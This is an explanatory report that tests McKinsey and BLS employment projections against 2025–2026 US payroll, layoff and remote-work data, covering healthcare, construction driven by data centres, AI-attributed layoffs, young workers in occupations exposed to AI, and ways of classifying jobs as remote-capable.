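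Job changes in the first year of the 2024 to 2034 projection period were mixed. BLS estimates of the number of customer service representatives fell by 148,000 between 2024 and 2025, almost as much as the agency had projected for the whole decade. The number of general secretaries fell by 54,000, more than the 31,000 projected for the decade. But the number of claims adjusters rose by 20,000, when the BLS had projected a fall, and the number of retail salespersons rose by 61,000. Revisions to the surveys can cause changes of this size, so one year is too short to show a trend.

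### McKinsey's earlier projections

The McKinsey Global Institute has published several estimates of how many American workers would need a new occupation by 2030. *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, published in 2017, estimated 16 million to 54 million, or up to a third of the workforce. A 2021 report, published after the pandemic had pushed shopping and office work online, estimated about 17 million. In 2023, the institute's report on generative AI counted 8.6 million changes of occupation between 2019 and 2022 and projected another 12 million by 2030.

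The 2026 report projects 11 million moves by 2035. If the moves are spread evenly, that is 1.1 million a year, compared with about 1.5 million in the 2023 report. The institute lowered its expected pace of change over three years in which AI improved greatly. It also moved the end date from 2030 to 2035, so there is no updated figure to check in 2030.

None of these projections has reached its end date, but data through 2025 allow a partial check. The upper end of the 2017 range required more than 4 million workers a year to change occupation for 13 years. Total employment fell sharply in 2020 but grew overall, from 158.3 million in 2017 to 170.3 million in 2025, and office support remains one of the country's largest occupational groups. The growth in employment is consistent with the 2017 report, which didn't predict a net loss of jobs. The rapid automation in the report's most extreme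 scenario has not happened so far.

The 2023 report's projection of 12 million moves is harder to judge. An even pace would have meant about 4.5 million by the end of 2025, but official employment totals don't show how many people left an occupation because demand for it fell. The institute's own counts don't resolve this either. Its 2023 figure of 8.6 million changes in three years is more than three times the roughly 2.4 million moves that the 2026 report gives for the same period, though the newer figure covers only moves between occupational groups.

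McKinsey has also changed which occupations it expects to shrink. In 2023 it said the biggest losses would likely be in food service, office support and customer service. Its 2026 summary lists transportation and logistics instead of food service, and the BLS now projects 607,400 more jobs in hotels and restaurants by 2035. Office support is on both McKinsey lists, and the BLS projects the largest losses there.

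## What payroll and hiring data show so far

American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. According to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier.

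Job growth has been slow over the past year, but continued growth at that pace would fit both McKinsey's projection and that of the BLS. McKinsey projects a net gain of 5 million jobs in ten years, or about 42,000 a month, and the BLS projects 5.9 million, or about 49,000 a month. The average from late 2015 to late 2025 was about 130,000 a month.

A single month of payroll data is weak evidence. According to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly jobs release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a monthly change in payrolls must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The BLS first put September's gain at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 a month later, and then cut it to 3,000.

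Unemployment fell largely because people left the labour force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, slightly more than the fall in the number of unemployed people. Part of the drop may be statistical, because the BLS updates its population estimates every January. The economist Carl Weinberg, quoted in the article, called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. His view is close to McKinsey's expectation of more jobs with fewer workers.

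Wage data so far don't support the idea that a nationwide shortage of workers is holding back job growth. Such a shortage should push wages up faster than prices, but hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose about 3.7 percent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested instead that high interest rates and inflation may be making employers cautious.

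The changes by industry are more informative than the total. The table compares October 2026 with October 2025, using the figures the BLS published in early November. Later revisions cut the total gain to about 807,000, and some of the industry figures will change too.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 18.6 million | +377,000 (+2.1 percent) |
| Social assistance | 5.4 million | +142,000 (+2.7 percent) |
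| Construction | 8.4 million | +124,000 (+1.5 percent) |
| Retail | 15.5 million | +63,000 (+0.4 percent) |
| Transportation and warehousing | 6.6 million | +17,000 (+0.3 percent) |
| Insurance | 2.9 million | −90,000 (−3.0 percent) |
| Information | 2.7 million | −119,000 (−4.2 percent) |
| All payroll jobs | 159.3 million | +885,000 (+0.6 percent) |

Healthcare and construction are adding jobs faster than the economy as a whole, as McKinsey projects. Retail and transportation, where McKinsey expects some of the largest losses, are still adding a few. Management, the third area of projected growth, isn't a separate category in the industry data because managers work in every industry.

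### Healthcare hiring and pay

Healthcare has about 12 percent of payroll jobs but a much larger share of job growth, though that share depends on the dates. In the year to September 2026, healthcare added an average of 31,000 jobs a month out of 48,000 overall, or 65 percent. In the year to October, it added 30,000 out of 67,000, or 45 percent. The first period includes October 2025, when a loss of 153,000 government jobs pulled down the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported little net change in total employment between April and November 2025. Healthcare kept growing in those months, so the rest of the economy combined must have lost jobs.

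Healthcare and social assistance together added about 519,000 jobs in the year to October, more than twice the average of about 220,000 a year that the BLS projects to 2035. Ten more years at the current pace would add more than 5 million jobs. Hiring may already be slowing, since healthcare added only 17,000 jobs in November, but the monthly figures vary too much to be sure.

Much of the growth is in home care, the fastest-growing and lowest-paid part of healthcare. Home health agencies added 80,000 jobs, a rise of 4.4 percent. Individual and family services, which include many non-medical home care agencies, added 149,000. Employment grew by only 0.9 percent in doctors' offices and 0.5 percent in assisted living and retirement communities.

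Pay in the sector is rising slowly. Average hourly earnings in private education and health services, which the BLS combines in its pay tables, rose 2.0 percent in the year to October, compared with 3.1 percent across the private sector. The shift towards home care explains a small part of the gap. Even if everyone in the two home care categories earned about $17 an hour, the median for an aide, their growing share of the workforce would lower average pay growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

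Slow pay growth is surprising in a sector where McKinsey expects shortages. One explanation is that shortages have eased. Vacancies in healthcare and social assistance peaked at about 2 million in 2022 and had fallen by roughly a third by 2025. Many providers may also be unable to afford higher pay, because public programmes set much of their income. Unemployment among people who last worked in education and health was 3.0 percent in October, below the 3.9 percent for all workers before seasonal adjustment, so there is no large pool of unemployed care workers.

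### What could stop an older population from creating jobs

If 100 people over 80 in a county each need an aide for two hours a day, they need 1,400 hours of care a week, or 40 aides working 35 hours each. If the number of people who need help rises to 150, the county needs 60 aides. But if whoever pays for the care also cuts each visit by a quarter, to an hour and a half, the county needs only 45 aides, which eliminates three quarters of the job growth.

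Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for many older Americans' long-term care and is the country's largest payer for such care. The federal government and the states fund it jointly. The budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 will reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Most of the direct savings come from younger adults, many of whom will have to prove from January 2027 that they work or study. But the law also limits the taxes on hospitals and other providers that states use to fund their share. States have to cover nursing homes under Medicaid, but most home care is optional, which makes it an obvious place to cut.

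The law's reduction averages $90 billion a year. As a rough estimate, if half of that would have paid for staff at $90,000 each, including benefits, that is about 500,000 jobs. Healthcare currently adds that many jobs in about 16 months, so the law could slow the growth considerably without stopping it. Home care could be affected much more than hospitals.

Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65, also has a shortfall. In 2025 its trustees projected that its hospital fund would run out in 2033, after which the fund's income would cover 89 percent of costs. Congress has never let the fund run out, but preventing that would require higher taxes, lower payments to hospitals or money from elsewhere in the budget.

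The supply of trained staff is another limit. Medicare pays for much of new doctors' hospital training, but in 1997 Congress capped the number of places the program funds and has raised the cap only slightly since. Nursing schools turn away tens of thousands of qualified applications a year, largely because they lack teachers and hospital placements. A student who starts a four-year nursing degree after 2031 won't graduate in time to fill a job in 2035, so schools have about five years to expand.

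Immigrants make up about a quarter of US doctors and a third of home care workers. Tighter immigration rules would reduce the supply of care workers as demand rises. McKinsey counts unfilled posts as labour demand, so its measure wouldn't fall as a result, but payroll data would show fewer jobs.

AI could also reduce the number of clinical staff needed per patient. Software already drafts doctors' notes and helps read scans. A doctor who saves an hour a day on notes can see more patients if she has a waiting list, and the clinic may then need more nurses. If there is no waiting list, the clinic may need fewer doctors. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but demand for radiologists grew. That growth is only limited reassurance, because the software of 2016 handled narrow tasks,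 such as finding one kind of abnormality, while current systems can also take a history, suggest a diagnosis and write the report.

### How much of construction's growth comes from data centres

Employment in home building and residential trades fell by about 40,000 in the year to October 2026, while the rest of the construction industry gained about 165,000 jobs. Nonresidential specialty contractors, such as the electricians and cooling engineers who fit out data centres, accounted for 101,000 of that gain.

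Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Goldman's figure was 212,000 in June. The estimate covers extra employment since 2022, so it depends on how much employment would have grown anyway. If a trade that builds data centres grew from 1 million jobs to 1.4 million, and normal growth would have taken it to 1.1 million, the extra employment is 300,000. If normal growth would have taken it to 1.2 million, the extra is only 200,000.

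Spending figures also point to a boom. *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026) reported that spending on data centres had grown at an annualised rate of 217 percent since May, or about 47 percent over four months. Spending jumped again in October, but Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, said that other projects were "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Some of the workers on data centres would presumably have been building something else, so the boom adds fewer jobs to the industry than the number of people working on data centres.

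Only about half of metropolitan areas gained construction jobs over the year, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Data centres, power plants and factories drove the growth, while other areas lost jobs.

Builders appear to be short of workers. Average hourly earnings in construction rose by 4.7 percent in the year to October, well ahead of inflation. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) also describes a sharp fall in the number of jobseekers with construction experience. The association lobbies for contractors, who want more training money and more immigrant workers, but the BLS pay figures support its account. The evidence from vacancies is less clear. Construction vacancies exceeded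 400,000 at times in 2023 and early 2024 but were mostly between 200,000 and 300,000 in 2025, before much of the recent surge in data-centre spending.

### Why building jobs can disappear while the buildings remain

Data centres employ many more people during construction than in operation. When Meta announced a very large one in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. Smaller sites often run with 100 people or fewer. Once the servers are installed, the remaining work is mostly security, maintenance and replacing equipment.

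The number of construction jobs therefore depends on how many data centres are under construction, regardless of how many already exist. If companies start 30 a year and each takes 2,000 people one year to build, that provides 60,000 construction jobs. After ten years at the same pace, there are 300 data centres and still 60,000 construction jobs, plus 30,000 permanent ones if each site employs 100 people. If companies then start only 15 a year, 30,000 construction workers lose their jobs, although the number of data centres is still rising.

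For data centres to keep adding construction jobs until 2035, companies would have to start more of them almost every year, or build larger ones. They might, if AI keeps improving and customers keep paying for it. According to Lichtenberg, companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. But the boom would stop contributing to job growth even if it only levelled off. The 319,000 jobs above trend are about as many as the BLS expects the whole construction industry to add in eight years, so losing them would cancel most of the industry's projected gain.

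So far the boom has created few jobs for people who run data centres. Employment in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting fell from 481,000 to 455,000 in the year to October. That category also includes firms that process data for other businesses, and their job losses may hide some growth at data centres. But any growth must be small compared with the number of people building data centres.

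The same arithmetic applies to building houses and offices, and a recession deepens the decline because most builders and buyers borrow. Construction employment fell from a peak of about 7.7 million in 2006 to about 5.4 million by early 2011, a loss of 30 percent, while total payroll employment fell by only about 6 percent in the recession. In November 2015 construction still had only 6.6 million jobs. An electrician who had retrained for the industry in 2005 could have been short of work for much of the next decade, even though the number of buildings in the country grew every year.

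Immigration enforcement affects construction by reducing the supply of workers. About a quarter of construction workers are immigrants, and the share is higher in trades such as roofing and drywall. The trades depend on one another, so if the roofers don't turn up, the electricians can't start. The economists Howard, Wang and Zhang studied an earlier deportation programme and found that it reduced home building and, on balance, work for US-born builders. Deporting some workers may therefore raise wages for those who can replace them while leaving fewer jobs in the industry overall.

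### Retail and office work

Retailers employed 15.6 million people in November 2015 and 15.5 million in October 2026, while total payrolls grew by more than 11 percent. If retail had kept its share of employment, it would have about 1.9 million more jobs today. Online shopping and self-service checkouts caused much of this gap before generative AI existed. Retail employment grew slightly over the past year, then fell by 6,000 in November, a change too small to be meaningful.

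A decline of this kind is easy for existing workers to cope with because many people leave shop jobs every year, so a chain can shrink its staff by hiring fewer replacements. The retail losses McKinsey projects would require a clear break from this pattern, and payroll data show no sign of one yet.

Recent data on office and administrative support are poor. The BLS counts occupations through its household survey, which it could not conduct in October 2025 because of the government shutdown. In October 2026 about 16.2 million people worked in these occupations. Their unemployment rate was 3.7 percent, lower than the 4.0 percent for construction and extraction workers. Laid-off clerks were evidently finding work, retiring or giving up the search rather than staying in the unemployment count.

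Some industries that employ many clerks lost jobs, while others added them. Insurance lost 90,000 jobs over the year and commercial banks lost 26,000. Business support services, which include call centres and debt collectors, shrank by 3.3 percent. But legal services grew by 1.9 percent, accounting firms barely changed, and firms that provide office administration to other companies grew by 4.7 percent. Some of that last increase may come from work that other industries have outsourced.

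### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

The monthly figures are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted a record 38,579 attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts that month. In October it counted 1,265, the lowest of the year. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies can choose which reason to give, so the drop does not mean that AI became less capable of replacing workers.

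Those choices make the count unreliable in both directions. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI, while a company that is replacing workers with AI may blame the economy to avoid a public argument. Some cuts also pay for AI that doesn't take over the work. If a firm dismisses 100 marketing staff to buy computing power, it may simply do less marketing. Lichtenberg reported that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work.

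The count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertise. Goldman has tried to include these by modelling AI's net effect on employment in the industries it affects most, and in June it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. It sees the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have had weaker payroll growth. The correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove AI caused the difference, because fast-adopting industries such as software also hired too many people during the pandemic.

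McKinsey's base case of 36 million jobs' worth of work displaced in ten years means an average of 300,000 a month, 27 times Goldman's estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Goldman's is net of some gains and McKinsey's is gross, but displacement would still have to accelerate a great deal. It might, partly because most workplaces have hardly started using AI. Only 25 percent of US business establishments used it in any function in Goldman's latest report, although adoption was 2.3 percentage points ahead of what firms had predicted six months earlier.

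### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

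The study mainly compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in the other three fifths. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and rose by about 10 percent in the other. The exposed group now has 89 workers for every 100 it had at the start, and would have 110 if it had kept pace with the other group. This 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline result. It was 15 percent in July 2025.

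Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers comes mainly from less hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn through experience.

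The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed the gap on higher interest rates, while other critics pointed to excessive hiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, argued that young people are struggling because employers are hiring few people of any kind. A general hiring slowdown would explain why young workers are doing worse than older ones, but not why young workers in less exposed occupations have gained jobs.

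Differences in education are a harder objection to answer. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, such as an oversupply of them. Or AI may be hurting them because it can do what they studied, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT was released.

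The sample also raises doubts because it contains too many large firms and manufacturers, too few shops and restaurants, and no new firms, since it follows the same firms throughout. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. In earlier versions, they emphasised estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring, but those estimates now depend more on the choice of method. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

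The 19 percent figure can also make the loss of work look larger than it is. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten graduates who would have become junior programmers become electricians instead, the groups change to 90 and 110. The first group is then 18 percent smaller than the second, although all 200 people have jobs. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, so much of the gap may come from young people taking different kinds of work.

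In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to examine the summer of 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. The survey includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

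The payroll study is fairly good evidence that employers have cut entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

If the pattern continues, McKinsey's figure of 11 million transitioning workers could be misleading about who is harmed. When employers stop hiring junior clerks, the people harmed are those who never get a first job. They don't count as transitioning workers because they had no occupation to leave.

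### How far two years of data can test a projection for 2035

Current data can rule out some paths to McKinsey's totals but not others. At an even pace, automation would displace 3.6 million jobs' worth of work in the first year, which would be hard to miss. If the cumulative total doubled every year to reach 36 million in 2035, it would be only about 70,000 in 2026 and just over 1 million in 2030. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month is already above that path. The doubling is hypothetical, but it illustrates why a quiet labour market in 2026 is as compatible with very large job losses by 2035 as with small ones.

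Goldman's economists found that companies have tended to delay layoffs from automation until downturns, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Until sales fall, a manager may keep a clerk whose work software could do. In November, Goldman expected the current period of little hiring and firing to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Data from the next recession would therefore be a much better test of McKinsey's displacement estimate than current data.

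Recent growth is a better guide to the future in healthcare than in construction. Healthcare added jobs throughout the recession of 2007 to 2009, because people still needed care, while construction lost more than a million. A construction boom that depends on a few technology companies' investment plans could end within a year or two. Construction employment in 2035 will depend on the projects that those companies and other clients decide to start in 2033 and 2034.

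## How researchers judge which jobs can be done remotely

Healthcare, social assistance and construction accounted for nearly three quarters of the jobs that US employers added in the year to October 2026. Most people in those fields have to work where the patient or building is. McKinsey expects this pattern to continue. Gioino reported its finding that about 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done remotely. The significance of that figure depends on which jobs McKinsey counted and how it tested whether they could be done remotely.

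### What the 76 percent counts

"Growing jobs" could mean all the jobs in occupations that McKinsey expects to grow, or only the jobs that those occupations add. Suppose care aide jobs, which are all on site, grow from 60 to 75, and accounting jobs, which could all be done at home, grow from 40 to 45. On-site work then makes up 60 percent of today's jobs but 75 percent of the added ones.

McKinsey's wording leaves unclear whether the 76 percent on-site share covers all jobs in growing occupations or only the added ones. Taken literally, a "growing job" is any job in a growing occupation. But Ramírez and colleagues also write of "growing employment" and place "much of the increase" in healthcare, construction and management, which sounds more like a count of added jobs. Estrada used "growing employment" for a statistic that the report gives for "growing jobs", as if the two were the same.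 If the 76 percent applies to the net gain of about 16 million jobs in growing occupations, roughly 12 million of those would be on site and 4 million could be remote.

How McKinsey decided which jobs can be done remotely is also unconfirmed. The report's glossary has no entry for it, and Gioino gave examples of on-site workplaces but no rule. The rule can matter a lot, because a job with two days of paperwork a week counts as remote under some definitions but not others.

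### The Dingel and Neiman method

Most research on the subject builds on *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations based partly on surveys of workers in each one. They chose 15 conditions and ruled out remote work for any occupation that met at least one.

Seven of the conditions concern the setting. An occupation fails if most of its workers are outdoors every day, or if the average worker:

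- uses email less than once a month
- deals with violent people at least once a week
- faces disease or infection at least once a week
- risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week
- spends most of the time walking or running
- spends most of the time in protective equipment

The other eight concern activities. An occupation fails if any of these is very important to it: general physical activity, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles or equipment, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, inspecting equipment or structures, or working directly with the public.

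Occupations that meet none of the 15 conditions accounted for 37 percent of American workers and 46 percent of wages. Dingel and Neiman also classified occupations by their own judgement and got 34 percent. They regarded 37 percent as an upper limit, since a job can meet none of the conditions and still need someone on site for a reason not on the list.

Three jobs show how the rule works. A nurse uses email but is exposed to infection far more often than once a week, so nursing can't be classed as remote. An electrician handles materials, repairs equipment and inspects wiring, any one of which would rule the job out. A medical coder reads patients' records and assigns the codes that hospitals use for billing. This work doesn't involve meeting patients, lifting or repairs, so it should pass all 15 tests, even though the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) classes it as healthcare.

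Construction managers are the hardest to classify. They spend much of the week on budgets, contracts and schedules, all of which they could do at home. But someone has to inspect the structure in person, so the method probably classifies the job as on site, like an electrician's. The method has no category for jobs that are half remote. It also ignores differences within an occupation, so a nurse who staffs a telephone advice line from home still counts as on site.

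### Methods that allow for part of a job

*Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) assessed jobs in more detail. Four of its researchers independently judged whether people could do each of 332 work activities at home, and each occupation's score was the share of its activities judged possible at home. A construction manager might score 50 percent instead of zero. The raters found that the most contentious activities were those that can be done at home in some industries but not others. For instance, training new staff by video may work at a bank but not on a construction site.

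McKinsey's researchers did something similar in 2020, so the 76 percent may plausibly come from their method. They analysed more than 2,000 activities in some 800 occupations across nine countries, and considered how much human contact each job needs and where people do it. According to the World Economic Forum (2020), they concluded that more than 20 percent of workers in advanced economies could work remotely three to five days a week without becoming less effective. McKinsey's *Working from home?* puts the upper limit of that share at a quarter.

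Instead of analysing tasks, other researchers ask workers whether they could work at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* covers 2024–25, and its *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019) covers 2017–18. Jobs such as nursing and electrical wiring didn't become much easier to do remotely in those seven years, so most of the increase probably came from employers' permission, better software and habits from the pandemic. The near match between 36.9 percent and Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent is a coincidence, because the survey figure may include people who can do only a small part of their job at home.

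### Whether 76 percent is high

McKinsey's figure is high by some of these standards and ordinary by others. The table includes a survey of 25,000 Americans that McKinsey and the polling firm Ipsos ran in spring 2022. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that 58 percent of respondents could work from home at least one day a week, including 35 percent who could work from home all five days.

| Measure of existing jobs | What counts as remote | Share that doesn't qualify |
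|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman, 2020 | The whole job | 63 percent |
| BLS, 2024–25 | Worker could work at home | 63 percent |
| BLS, 2017–18 | Worker could work at home | 71 percent |
| McKinsey and Ipsos, 2022 | At least one day a week | 42 percent |
| McKinsey and Ipsos, 2022 | Five days a week | 65 percent |
| McKinsey task analysis, 2020 (advanced economies) | Three to five days a week, with no loss of effectiveness | 75 to 80 percent |

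Comparing growing jobs with existing ones requires the same rule for judging which can be done remotely. Compared with Dingel and Neiman's estimate for existing jobs, growing jobs are 13 percentage points more likely to be on site. But if McKinsey reused its 2020 rule, growing jobs are about as likely to be on site as existing ones, and the 76 percent figure does not indicate a shift toward on-site work.

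Dingel and Neiman's results for each occupational group allow a rough estimate of the share of growing jobs that are remote-capable. They classify 87 percent of management jobs as remote-capable, compared with 5 percent for healthcare practitioners, 2 percent for healthcare support and none in construction. If all the growth were in these fields and a quarter of it were in management, about 24 percent of growing jobs would be remote-capable and 76 percent would not, which matches McKinsey's figure. The match suggests that growing jobs are more tied to a place than the average job, though it proves nothing about McKinsey's method.

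In the same calculation, the on-site share depends on how much of the growth comes from management. It would be 84 percent if management supplied only 15 percent of the growth, and 68 percent if management supplied 35 percent. Past projections for management have been poor, so the 76 percent figure could easily be off by several points even if McKinsey classified every job correctly.

### Jobs that could be remote and jobs that are

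Far fewer people work at home than could do so. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in 2025, 22.4 percent of people at work did at least some paid work at home in a given week, and 10.5 percent did all their paid work there. Hill (2026), in *Remote And Hybrid Work Aren't Going Anywhere, New Census Data Suggests*, described the share working at home as stable at about 22 percent despite orders to return to the office.

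| Occupational group | Remote-capable (Dingel and Neiman) | Worked at home some or all hours, 2025 | All hours, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100 percent | 65.4 percent | 36.1 percent |
| Education and libraries | 98 percent | 15.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Management | 87 percent | 37.9 percent | 16.5 percent |
| Office and administrative support | 65 percent | 25.1 percent | 14.0 percent |
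| Healthcare practitioners | 5 percent | 13.1 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Healthcare support | 2 percent | 10.2 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Construction and extraction | 0 percent | 3.4 percent | 0.8 percent |

Teachers show the widest gap between how many people the method estimates could work at home and how many do. They can teach by video, and did in 2020, but few parents or school boards want them to. In healthcare, more people work at home than the method estimates could. Some practitioners see patients by video or finish their notes in the evening, and some support workers may be relatives paid by a public programme to care for someone they live with.

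The gap for managers matters more to McKinsey's projection. If new managers work at home as often as current ones do, more than 60 percent of them will go to a workplace every day, even if they could do their tasks at home. The 76 percent figure therefore probably understates how many growing jobs will require people to be at a workplace.

Employers' decisions can change these numbers quickly. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) notes that President Trump ordered federal employees back to their offices. SQ Magazine, citing BLS data, put the share of federal workers teleworking at 18.2 percent in April 2025, down from 31.3 percent a year earlier, a drop that changes in their tasks are unlikely to explain.

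Another government survey, in which people account for a whole day, gives a higher figure. Allwork.Space's *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push* (2026) reported that 34.9 percent of full-time workers did some work at home on an average day in 2025, up from 33.4 percent in 2024. The survey counts people who answer a few emails after a day at the office, whereas the 22.4 percent covers only work at home for pay. In WorldatWork's summary of the same survey, 35 percent of people worked at home on days they worked and 70 percent worked at their workplace, so at least 5 percent did both on the same day.

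Hours give a better idea of how much work has moved home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People who teleworked or worked at home for pay* reports an average of 26.5 hours of telework a week for teleworkers outside agriculture, and 17.2 for those who split their time between home and a workplace. If the average working week is about 38 hours, people do roughly 16 percent of all work at home.

### Remote jobs in the 2026 hiring market

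Someone looking for a new job has fewer remote options than these averages suggest. Only 4 percent of new job postings in the first quarter of 2026 were fully remote and 19 percent were hybrid, according to figures from the staffing firm Robert Half cited by SQ Magazine. Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026) reported that remote postings then rose 33 percent in the third quarter, the third quarterly increase in a row. That increase would raise a 4 percent share to only 5.3 percent, although the two figures may not cover the same postings.

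Scripps News reports that most remote openings favour experienced workers. A clerk who has to change occupation starts with little experience in the new one, so remote work is least available to the people it would save from having to relocate.

Researchers can also use job postings to judge whether a job can be done remotely. *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026) matched about 48 million new hires to postings that the same employer had placed for the same kind of job in the same area during the previous three months. If more than half of the postings offered any remote work, the job counted as remote. This method captures what employers offer, which O\*NET can't, but only 55.8 percent of the hires in the US sample had a matching posting. The method also doesn't distinguish between jobs that offer one day a week at home and jobs that offer five.

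### Why remote work and AI exposure overlap

A medical coder receives and returns work as files. A hospital that lets a coder in Ohio work from home could also hire one in Manila, or buy software that reads the same records. Because the job needs no physical presence, people can do it from home and AI can take it over without a robot. The McKinsey Global Institute found during the pandemic that nearly all potential remote work was in computer-based office jobs, which employ about a third of workers in advanced economies. Office support is also where the institute now expects the most automation.

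Some studies of AI select for remote-capable work from the start. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) began with 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. Its researchers used GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, to pick out the occupations that mainly use computers and the tasks that people can finish on one. They also removed infrequent tasks and those with missing data, which left 2,131 tasks (11 percent) in 287 occupations (31 percent). Any overlap with remote work in such a study partly results from how the researchers chose the tasks.

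*Working with AI* (2025) is more informative because it covers physical work too. It scored occupations by how well their activities match what people use Microsoft's Copilot for, using the same O\*NET list of 332 activities that the pandemic researchers rated for home working. Interpreters and writers ranked near the top, while nursing assistants and roofers ranked near the bottom. Passenger attendants also ranked near the top because much of their job is giving people information, which AI can help with, even though they still have to be on board.

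The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests directly whether AI can do remote work. It is unrelated to the pandemic researchers' home-working score of the same name. The test consists of 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That score is too old to show what AI can do now, because models have since learned to complete much longer tasks.

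A high score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could replace remote employees. The index sorts its projects by the categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, rather than O\*NET's, partly because O\*NET describes the continuing duties of long-term workers. An employed architect, for example, has to notice when a client changes the budget, months after a freelancer would have delivered the floor plan and left.

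### Where the overlap breaks down

On-site jobs aren't necessarily safe from automation. Cashiers have to be in the shop, yet the BLS expects their occupation to lose more jobs than any other by 2035, and self-service checkouts don't need advanced AI. Most managers could work remotely and AI can do many of their tasks, but McKinsey expects demand for managers to grow because someone has to make decisions and take responsibility for those decisions.

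The jobs McKinsey expects to decline aren't especially suited to remote work. By Dingel and Neiman's rule, 65 percent of office support jobs can be done remotely, but only 28 percent of sales jobs and 3 percent of transportation jobs can. If half of the declining jobs were in office support and a quarter each in sales and transportation, about 40 percent could be done remotely, close to the 37 percent for all jobs. Many people who have to change occupation would therefore move from one on-site job to another.

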